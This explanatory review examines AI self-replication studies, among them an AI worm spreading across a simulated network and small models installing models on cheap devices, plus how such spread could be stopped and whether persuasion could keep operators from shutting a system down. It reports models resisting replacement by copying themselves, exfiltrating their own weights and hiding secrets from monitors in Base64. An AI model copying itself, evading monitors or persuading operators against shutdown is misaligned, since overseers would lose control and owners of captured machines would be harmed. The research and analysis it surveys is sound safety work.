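| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The table shows that breaking in was often easier than installing a working copy of the model. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time but almost never got a working model onto it. A system that could only hack would have failed at that second step. These targets were easy to break into, so breaking in might be the harder step on better-defended machines, but a system that spreads by itself needs to be competent at system administration as well as good at hacking.

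Air and colleagues say that the failures late in a run mostly came from running out of working memory or time, not from a limit on capability. This is too generous, because keeping track of a long job and finishing it before a deadline are a large part of the task, and a system outside the laboratory would have to do both.

Researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one instruction, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. This shows that a small model can copy itself repeatedly, but not how often it would succeed. If each step had an independent 33% chance, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. In a separate test, copies of the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against their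 second target in 9% of runs and their third in 6%.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes one expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers the speed of improvement the most important finding. The rise from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 took nine months, from May 2025 to February 2026. In the experiment, the researchers told the models where the target was, and the target had no defensive software and a processor powerful enough to run the copy. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet would probably be the main difficulty.

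### The Toronto worm

A month later, Guan and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, published the most complete experiment so far. They built an AI worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, which included servers, office machines and small connected devices. The worm ran on a single open-weight model from 2025, with no extra training. The model was small enough to fit on one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The worm started on one machine with no information about the rest of the network, and nobody intervened after that.

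They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies of copies of copies and so on. (The paper also says that it took over 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 as a share of 31.3. As a share of all 33 machines it is 70%.)

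Individual attacks were much less reliable than a reader might infer from these totals. In his newsletter Import AI, Clark multiplies the success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying the worm, and gets about 37% for a full attack. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy that approached the machine differently.

Trying again had limits, though. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Yet after a week, more than 12 machines on average were still free of the worm, and the hard-to-infect ones had survived many attempts. The copies all ran the same model and evidently shared its weaknesses.

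In about two thirds of the failed break-ins, the worm chose a suitable method but failed because it wrote faulty code for it.

Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm received public descriptions of these flaws while it was running, and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Unlike earlier worms, it therefore did not depend on a preset list of flaws, although other people had already discovered and explained the ones it used.

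The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and no software or person tried to stop the worm. But the researchers deliberately left out features for hiding or resisting removal, which a criminal would probably have included.

A less obvious limitation is that all the worm's copies relied on a shared pool of graphics processors outside the simulated network. Guan and colleagues set it up this way to run 15 experiments at once with the equipment they had. In the design, the worm installs its model on any captured machine that has a suitable graphics processor, and copies on weaker machines send their requests there. Guan and colleagues say that such a worm has no single point whose removal would stop it. In the experiments, however, each copy passed its requests back through its parent copies to the machine where the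 worm had started, so disconnecting that machine would have left every copy without a model.

They tested the missing part separately. When they gave the worm administrator access to machines with graphics processors, it set up its model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Both parts of a self-sustaining worm therefore work reasonably well in the laboratory, and they seem likely to work together, although the long runs did not demonstrate this.

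### What the harness supplied

Earlier evaluations had concluded that models this small were too weak to be a serious hacking threat. Guan and colleagues disagree, and their explanation is probably the most important part of the paper for assessing limited systems. They distinguish the information a model has from its ability to reason and decide. A small model may correctly identify the kind of flaw a website has but lack the exact wording needed to exploit it. A larger model has memorised more of these details. If the harness looks them up and supplies them at the right moment, the small model can often exploit the flaw.

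The harness also compensated for small models' tendency to forget a password they found earlier, repeat an attack that has already failed, or try a later step before finishing an earlier one. The researchers divided each attack into eight phases and used ordinary code to check that each was complete before the next began. Within a phase, the harness called the model several times, each with a narrow question. In one call the model proposed a plan, in another it compared the plan with what had already failed, and in another it judged whether the attack was making progress. The harness kept notes between calls and shared useful discoveries among the copies.

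The researchers' help made the clearest difference in copying. The model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm's software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools for the routine parts and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. With these tools, the worm copied itself in 88% of the cases in which it had taken control of a machine.

Other experiments also support the view that whether a model copies itself depends partly on its harness. Pan and colleagues got complete copies from models weaker than the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested, and they think those companies' harnesses had failed to bring out what the models could do. In Palisade's experiment, one agent was supposed to break in and then launch a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target 30 times but launched the second agent only 15 times, so the other 15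 break-ins produced no copy. Dividing the work differently might have led to copies in some of those cases.

Guan and colleagues report that most failed break-ins came from faulty code, which they attribute to the model's limited size. They therefore go too far when they endorse the view that the harness, rather than the model's raw ability, limits these systems. A harness can repeat a fact to a model more easily than it can make the model write code carefully.

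The finding means that a system doesn't need to have all its abilities inside the model. Here, the worm carries a harness, which is software that makes up for the model's weakest steps, so this help doesn't depend on a person whom police could arrest or a service that a company could withdraw. The harness's developers had a good general understanding of computer networks and put enough of it into the software for a mediocre model to use. The result is a broad but weak model inside a program built for one purpose, and neither part has general intelligence.

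Such a harness is also limited because its designers can supply only the knowledge they expect the worm to need. The Toronto worm could go somewhat beyond this. On a few occasions it rewrote its own code to get past a machine's security controls, which is why the researchers kept all their containment measures outside the simulated computers. But nobody was trying to stop the worm, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it would cope with defenders who changed their methods.

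### Small models on cheap devices

The machines in these experiments had powerful graphics processors or could send queries to a machine that did. If a self-copying model needed such hardware, it could run in fairly few places. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October, investigates whether cheaper devices would be enough, including smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

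A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. As in Palisade's tests of Claude, it installed a different model, not a copy of itself. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news account of the study, identifies the installer as Qwen3.5-9B and the installed model as Llama 3.1 8B. The task is still demanding because each type of device has its own processor, operating system and error messages, and the model had to work out by itself what each one needed.

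Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. The steps are roughly to find a target, gain control of it, get a model running there, and start the next round. Errors at each step compound, so a model can do well when tested on each step separately and still usually fail to complete the whole process. According to the Chinese account, letting each generation pass on its notes about solving installation problems raised the success rate for installation from 45% to as much as 84%. A copy can therefore benefit from its predecessors' mistakes without any new training.

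GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, could carry out the steps in sequence. In an isolated network of eight machines, it spread an 8-billion-parameter model to all eight in four runs out of five and to seven in the other. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests were simplified, with some security steps removed. The model that GLM-5.2 installed was also much easier to move and run than a leading model would be.

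The researchers, not an AI system, split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. The boxes could run the model, but only at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 100-token command takes more than four minutes.

The finding about small models seems to conflict with Palisade's result that Qwen3.6-27B completed the whole process in a third of its runs. The results probably differ because Palisade gave its model more help. The model attacked one known target that already had a suitable graphics processor, and a separate agent did the copying. Whether a small model can replicate depends on the harness and the target as well as the model, so no single parameter count marks the point where replication becomes possible.

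Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small models able to spread their own weights may be possible soon after. The forecast had not been resolved by early December. The closest evidence since then is Irregular's October results for GLM-5.3, but those are for a flagship model rather than a small one, and they measure attacks rather than copying. A small model that passed the tests would still have to find its own targets and get past the security measures that the researchers removed.

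### Instructions and motives

In nearly all of these experiments, people told the system to spread. The Toronto group built its worm to take over as many machines as possible, and Palisade told its system to break into a machine and copy itself. Air and colleagues say they measured whether a model can replicate, not whether it tends to. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that a model would copy itself without being told to.

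The models sometimes refused to copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its first 124 runs, often because it treated the task as unauthorised access. But the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task. Anyone who has an open model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

Pan and colleagues describe one trial that comes closer to showing a motive for self-copying. They gave a Qwen model a file announcing that a new version would replace it, and asked it to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. The model decided that shutting down would interrupt those processes, and copied itself to another server. Nobody had told it to copy itself, but the instruction to keep the system running gave it a reason to, and the file may have suggested the idea by citing the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade.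 A single trial also cannot show how often this would happen.

Still, the trial fits the shutdown experiments, in which having an assigned task was enough to make some models resist shutdown. If continuing to run helps a model complete a task, having a copy on another machine may help too. Air and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. They also report that the UK institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute recorded no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

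The most capable models are closed, so a misaligned one would also have to steal its own weights from its developer before it could copy them, and then find enough hardware to run on. These experiments mostly avoided that obstacle. A small open model's weights are already public and it can run on far less hardware, so the systems that could spread most easily at present are not the ones best at hacking.

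A person could deliberately release a worm built on an open model. The worm could copy the model's weights because they are public, and one sentence of instructions would be enough to make it spread, even if the model had no motive of its own to do so.

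## Whether a self-spreading AI could be stopped

The Morris worm spread across the United States overnight, and most sites were free of it two days later. Conficker was still on hundreds of thousands of computers after several years. How long a self-copying program lasts depends on how quickly people remove it as well as how quickly it spreads. The replication experiments measured only spread, because nobody in them tried to remove the copies.

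### A simple growth model

Let N be the number of infected machines. Suppose each of them infects b new machines per day, and people clean or disconnect a fraction d of the infected machines per day. N then changes at the rate (b − d)N, so after t days

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

If b is 0.33, each machine infects another about every three days. If d is 0.10, the difference is 0.23, and N doubles every 0.69/0.23 = 3 days. It grows from 100 to a million in 9.2/0.23 = 40 days. These values are invented, but they make it easy to compare possible responses:

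| b | d | What happens to N | Time from 100 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.10 | Doubles every 3 days | 40 days |
| 0.33 | 0.20 | Doubles every 5 days | 71 days |
| 0.165 | 0.10 | Doubles every 11 days | 142 days |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | Stays the same | Never |
| 0.33 | 0.66 | Halves every 2 days | Never |

Raising d to 0.33 halts the worm's growth but does not get rid of the worm. If people raise d that far only when a million machines are infected, the number stays at a million until d rises further.

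A worm that starts on one machine may also die out by luck, for example if someone cleans that machine before it infects another. In this model the chance of this is d/b, or about 30%. With ten independent starting machines, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than one in 100,000, so the first few days matter a great deal.

The model assumes that the supply of vulnerable machines never runs out. *AgentWorm* (2026) drops this assumption. It projects how a worm would spread among 40,000 installations of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, if people cleared 5% of infections in each cycle of contact between agents. Cleaned agents can catch the worm again, so the infection levels off instead of growing for ever or dying out. In the simpler notation, it settles at a share 1 − d/b of the vulnerable machines, which is 70% for the values above. Cleaning machines without closing the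 hole that let the worm in only lowers that level.

The other big omission is that b and d change over time. A worm infects the easiest machines first, so b tends to fall. Before anyone notices the worm, d is close to zero. Afterwards it can jump, because one patch may protect millions of machines within days.

### Powerful machines and neglected ones

Each copy in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If a copy never failed and always had another target ready, b would be between 24 and 48 per day, far above 0.33. Finding suitable machines is therefore likely to limit b much more than copying speed does. The largest model that copied itself needed about 119 gigabytes of files and two top-end graphics processors, and Air and colleagues note that few servers on the open internet have such hardware. The smaller models needed one graphics processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an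 hour, so whoever pays for the machine has a good reason to investigate unexplained use.

Televisions and smart ovens are far more numerous, and hardly anyone checks what they are running, but they are slow. *Relative Deterrence* (Henry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a full setup on their cheap television boxes would take between 28 and 150 hours. If N counts running copies of the model rather than boxes, b would be at most about 0.86 for the fastest setup and 0.16 for the slowest, even if every attempt succeeded. At those rates, with d at 0.10, the number of copies would double in about a day for the fastest setup and 12 days for the slowest. This roughly agrees with Zhou and Freeman, who expect a doubling time of days.

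These devices also lower d. Henry adds that the model can run without administrator rights, and that a worm can reinfect many of the devices after a restart. Mirai, a 2016 program with no AI that took over cameras and home routers, survived the same way. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but another infected device often reinfected the camera within minutes.

Memory is a harder limit. The smallest model that can do the whole job is still larger than the largest one such devices can practically run. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a model with one billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and let it control three devices. It worked out that "about a third" meant 33, but it also tried to turn on a garage light that did not exist. A worm that made mistakes like this would not spread far, although small models are improving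 quickly.

A self-spreading AI would therefore run well only on machines that are scarce and relatively well watched, and badly on neglected ones. Better small models would weaken this tradeoff, and so would the Toronto worm's design, in which copies on weak machines send their queries to a captured machine with a graphics processor.

### Detecting it and closing its routes

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks the size of a self-spreading AI's files would reveal it. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him comparing sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network to swinging a ball and chain around a china shop.

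Air and colleagues reply that detection is possible but difficult. Their models moved the files in several ways and configured each copy differently, so defenders could not look for one fixed pattern. Companies that work with AI also routinely move large models. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If each infected machine had the same chance of discovery every day, a ten-day median would make d about 0.07, even if people cleaned each machine as soon as they found the worm.

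That figure comes from intrusions in general, including many by people who took care to stay hidden, so a worm that moves 119 gigabytes at a time might not last ten days. O'Reilly's objection is strong for large models but much weaker for a model with 8 billion parameters. Stored at four bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 4 gigabytes, about the size of a film.

Patching works less well against an AI worm than against earlier worms, which had a fixed set of methods. Suppose an AI worm can use ten flaws, each accounting for a tenth of its new infections. Fixing one reduces b only from 0.33 to about 0.30. If d is 0.10, people would have to fix seven flaws to bring b below d.

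Other defences don't depend on knowing which flaw the worm will use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that dividing a network into separate segments, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines would still block the Toronto worm's paths. A worm can't reach a machine it has no connection to, however skilled it is at attacking. But hospitals, factories and banks connected their machines for good reasons and can't keep them disconnected for long.

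It is also unclear how much an AI worm would need an exceptional software flaw to spread between organisations. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck. These work against widely used software, need no action by the user, and let the attacker run commands with high privileges. The Toronto worm spread without them by finding an ordinary weakness on each machine, but every machine on its network was reachable and had one. On the internet, the worm could try many more machines. If it tried 330 a day and succeeded against one in a thousand, b would be 0.33. A model on a television box might take several minutes to write a single command, but ordinary scanning software could do most of the search.

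Defenders can use AI too. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as a kind of white blood cell. This seems promising inside an organisation's own network, where defenders can run the best available models on proper hardware, while the worm is limited to models that run on the machines it has captured. Releasing agents onto other people's computers is riskier. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and installed the patch against it, but Welchia's own traffic clogged networks.

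### Why the lack of a central server matters

Many criminal networks of infected computers take orders from a few servers, which the police can seize. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers behind one such network, Emotet, and later used them to send an update that removed the malware from infected computers.

Stopping a worm that carries its own model would require disabling every copy. Each of Palisade's copies ran its model locally and needed nothing from the machine it came from. Seizing servers would still help where many copies run on machines rented from the same cloud company, which could switch them all off, but it would do little about copies on television boxes in people's homes.

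Having no centre also has disadvantages for the worm. Conficker's creators could improve every copy at once by publishing one set of instructions. Without a centre, each copy has to discover improvements separately unless the copies communicate, which gives investigators something to trace.

AI companies' safeguards do not apply to a worm that runs on an open-weight model. A company can train its model to refuse hacking requests, limit how many requests each customer makes, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, as Anthropic did during the espionage campaign. These measures work because customers' requests go to the company's computers. An open-weight model runs on whatever computer someone installs it on, and its developer never sees the requests. Whoever releases the worm can also train the model beforehand to stop refusing.

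An agent that keeps using a company's model is much easier to stop. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that copy their personality, such as their instructions and memories, instead of a model's weights. These are a few small text files that could be copied quickly without attracting attention, but every copy would still need a model to run on. If that model belongs to a company, the company can stop all the copies by closing their accounts, unless they can switch to an open-weight model elsewhere. The post mentions Moltbunker, a project that claims to let AI agents run copies of themselves on a network without gatekeepers. It says the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could plausibly appear within about a year.

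### How much do the sceptics' objections weaken the results?

O'Reilly also objects that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", and that the outcome might look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues accept most of this. Their targets had no firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection, and the websites stored login details in places where real ones rarely keep them. A real attacker would usually need extra steps. The devices in Anthropic's test were even easier to break into. Saxton reports that they had an open port that required no password. Saxton also reports that the researchers call their results an upper bound and write that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

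Palisade argues in its defence that its main contribution was the stage after the break-in, and that models' hacking skills are advancing anyway. The researchers also did not tune their harnesses or train any model for the task, so the results may understate what a determined developer could achieve. Landymore also quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, predicting that a rogue AI will soon be impossible to shut down. These points are a fair defence of the experiment, but they do not support Ladish's prediction, because it depends on d, which the experiment did not measure.

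The objection about soft targets shows only that a typical well-run company could probably keep such a worm out or remove it. The worm could still spread if there were enough badly run companies to keep b above d.

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the more immediate danger is criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. He considers self-replication less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords, and thinks a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too many resources to feasibly copy itself. He is probably right on both points. Neither conflicts much with the research, since Air and colleagues also treat deliberate release by people as a threat, and think it faces fewer obstacles than an escape by a rogue model. If nobody can stop a worm, including the criminal who released it, then its human origin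 makes little difference to whether control has been lost.

### What happened to METR's threat model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct danger. AI companies were already watching for this ability. Anthropic's first safety policy, for example, made autonomous replication one of the triggers for stricter safeguards.

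The companies have since given self-replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, which did not by itself require the stricter safeguards, and dropped it from its thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. These changes are poor evidence that replication has become less of a concern, because models were getting much better at it over the same period. The changes may be more reasonable for closed models, which would first have to steal their own weights, than for open models. Neither company's policy covers open models released by others.

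METR has also studied what rogue AI might do inside AI companies. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a tester placed inside Anthropic found weaknesses that a model could exploit, but leading models were very bad at some of what that would take. They often tried to hide secrets from the AI systems monitoring them by writing in Base64, a standard text encoding that those systems can read as easily as plain text.

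### A goal or only a habit of copying?

A system that has spread to a million machines has not necessarily done much harm. If it only copies itself, it wastes electricity and slows the machines down, and it does the most damage when it happens to reach somewhere critical, such as a hospital's computers. That would be expensive and infuriating, but a catastrophe would require something more, such as an instruction to destroy data, access to equipment that can injure people, or a goal that the captured machines help it pursue.

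Even a large number of captured machines may give the AI little computing power. Anthropic's researchers needed 15 television boxes to run one model at 0.39 tokens per second. A million boxes could therefore run about 67,000 copies, which would produce a total of about 26,000 tokens per second. A few servers in a data centre can match that. Each copy would also run extremely slowly, which is a serious handicap against defenders who respond within hours. Destruction requires much less reasoning. Mirai had no intelligence at all, yet it knocked major websites offline by flooding them with traffic from captured cameras and routers.

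Copying also doesn't imply a lasting goal. Zhang and colleagues (2025, cited by Air and colleagues) found that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when the models had access to a server cluster. A model that copies itself to handle a heavy workload has no reason to continue once the work is finished. An open-ended instruction to spread is more dangerous because it has no point of completion.

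### Selection among copies

Natural selection could make even a system with no goal harder to remove. For this to happen, copies must differ in ways that affect how long they last, and they must pass those differences on. Copying a model exactly produces no differences, and random changes to its weights would mostly damage it. But an AI worm could also pass on changes to its instructions, its notes and the code around the model. The Toronto worm occasionally rewrote its own code.

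Suppose the common version of a worm has a d of 0.10, and one copy in a thousand has a change that halves d to 0.05. If b is the same for both, the rare version takes about 138 days to become as numerous as the common one. If defenders then find a method that raises d to 0.33 for the common version but does not affect the rare one, the common version stops growing and the rare one catches up in about 25 days. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. Defenders would do better to use several unrelated methods at once, since few copies are likely to survive all of them.

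Selection could favour less harmful copies of the worm, because those that use little power and never give the owner a reason to look may last longest. Selection would also be slow by biological standards. In the example where N grows from 100 to a million in 40 days, the worm goes through about 13 doublings, which a fast-growing bacterium can complete in under five hours. However, a language model can make deliberate changes instead of relying on chance. The replication experiments were short and had no defenders, so they provide no evidence of selection for copies that can survive defenders' efforts to remove them.

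### Surviving organised opposition

Selection and repeated attempts can partly replace intelligence, but mostly against defences that stay the same. People trying to remove a worm can change the conditions it faces by passing a law that makes internet providers cut off infected devices, persuading manufacturers to recall a product, or arresting anyone who is helping it. Since a language-model worm reads text on the machines it enters, they could also plant text there that misleads it. To cope with these changes, the worm would have to predict what its opponents would do, and the models that tried to hide secrets in Base64 were bad at this.

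A limited system could probably survive organised opposition as a remnant on neglected devices, as the Conficker worm did, because this takes very little adaptation. Remaining a serious threat to people determined to remove it is much harder, and seems to require most of the broad abilities that a limited system lacks. The system's creators could supply those abilities by watching the defenders and releasing improved versions. In that case, finding the creators might do more to end the outbreak than cleaning infected machines.

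## Whether a system skilled only in persuasion could keep people from stopping it

A system that could persuade people to leave it running would not need to spread or hide to survive, as a worm on the open internet does. A chatbot might be better at persuasion than any human and unremarkable at everything else. It couldn't break into a computer or copy itself, but whenever its operators considered switching it off, it would convince them to wait another month. It would be resisting them, and if it never failed, they would in practice be unable to stop it.

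Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in October 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, and that this might have "some very strange outcomes". *AI Worship* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post written in response, predicts new religions led by AI systems that out-argue human clergy.

Altman predicted only the order in which two abilities would arrive. This does not imply that a system that is superb at persuasion could be weak at everything else.

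### The AI-box games

Long before chatbots could argue well, Eliezer Yudkowsky used role-plays to test a related claim that people could keep even a superhuman AI locked in an isolated computer simply by refusing to let it out. He played the AI, and someone who was sure they could do this played its gatekeeper.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The players talk by text for two hours, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper types that the AI is out. The gatekeeper must keep talking throughout but can refuse every request. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the phrase does not count.

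According to Arepo's *AI in a box* (2011), Yudkowsky won the first two games, although both gatekeepers had thought it unlikely or impossible that they would release the AI. The players kept their conversations secret. Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars and lost two. Other people have played since, and *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half.

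The games suggest that some people are too confident in their ability to refuse, but they are weak evidence about real operators. The players were a small group of volunteers with an interest in the subject, and nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Little was at stake in the early games. Yudkowsky's post about them, *shut up and do the impossible*, quotes a reader who could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously when there was $10 to win. The rules also required the gatekeeper to listen for two hours, while a real operator can end the conversation.

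*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* adds that the world would probably look different if a few hours of conversation could easily wear down a person's commitments. Its example is a hypothetical in which Yudkowsky is in prison for tax evasion. If the games were a good guide, he should have a fair chance of talking his way out, and so should other eloquent prisoners.

The biggest problem with applying these games to limited systems is that a person played the AI. The games may show what someone with ordinary human intelligence can do in two hours, but not that a system without that intelligence could do the same.

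### Contests between models and people

Researchers have since tested real models on many thousands of people. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 participants for short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

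When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved toward their opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human opponent's.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the personal information made any difference.

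The human debaters had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by paying human persuaders when they succeeded. Some of the 1,242 participants took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Others tried to talk them into a particular answer, right or wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader in half of the pairings.

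When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Both figures include many answers that people would have chosen anyway, so the error rates show the effect of deception more clearly. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. This rose to 38% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 45% when Claude did. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was better than people at deceiving quiz takers but not significantly more persuasive overall.

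*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a model persuasive. 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at first.

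Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the listener added less than one point, which is another reason to doubt that GPT-4 succeeded in the debates mainly because of personal details.

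The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But false claims do not seem to have made the model more persuasive, since telling a model to make up information did not increase persuasion. Accuracy more likely fell because a model runs out of good evidence when it tries to make as many claims as possible.

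*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some earlier studies found models at least as persuasive as people while others found them less so, and attributes much of the variation to context. Few of those studies had used highly skilled human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues, research them in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. Leading models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

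The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A further experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

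Altman was at least partly right. By 2026, models could out-persuade experts in text conversations while still failing at some tasks that people find easy.

### Small models

A small model can be persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, more persuasive by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

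But the program that chose the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations. As in the Toronto worm, outside software supplied what a weak model lacked.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training an even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to persuade by itself. The 1,800 training scenarios are simulated, and each gives the listener a hidden personality and a starting level of trust. A model that learns to persuade simulated listeners may be much less successful with real people.

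The closest thing to a specialist persuader may be a 2022 system built to ask for donations. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), it used models with at most 500 million parameters and achieved a donation rate of 67%. That figure alone does not show how many donors would have given anyway. A system built only to ask for donations would also have no useful arguments to offer if people were deciding whether to shut it down.

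### Do the effects last?

If a system talks its operators out of shutting it down, they can still change their minds later, so it matters a great deal how long persuasion lasts.

In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study with expert debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

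By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot's influence on the moral judgments of about 50 participants was still present two weeks later, and was numerically larger than at first. But two weeks is a short time, and the sample was tiny compared with those of the other studies.

Most of the effect of one conversation thus seems to disappear within a year. A system that talks to its operators every day could renew the effect, but repeated contact also gives people time to learn not to trust it. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. People followed Claude's advice much less often after recognising that it was arguing for a wrong answer. Recognising that a human persuader was doing so had no significant effect.

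### From a survey answer to an off switch

The participants in these studies were paid volunteers with time to talk, who had no duty to resist persuasion and lost nothing by changing their minds about a political issue. An operator with good evidence that a system is dangerous is in a very different position. If she begins at 95 on a 100-point scale of support for switching it off, and the system lowers her support by 15 points, she is still at 80 and will probably switch it off.

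An average can hide large changes in a few people, though. In the experiment with expert debaters, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Some of them may have been nearly neutral at the start, but a system that needs to persuade only one operator might succeed by chance.

The best methods for changing people's opinions can also differ from the best methods for getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, in experiments with 14,779 participants. In the second of two experiments, talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue, one of the best ways to change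 their opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign.

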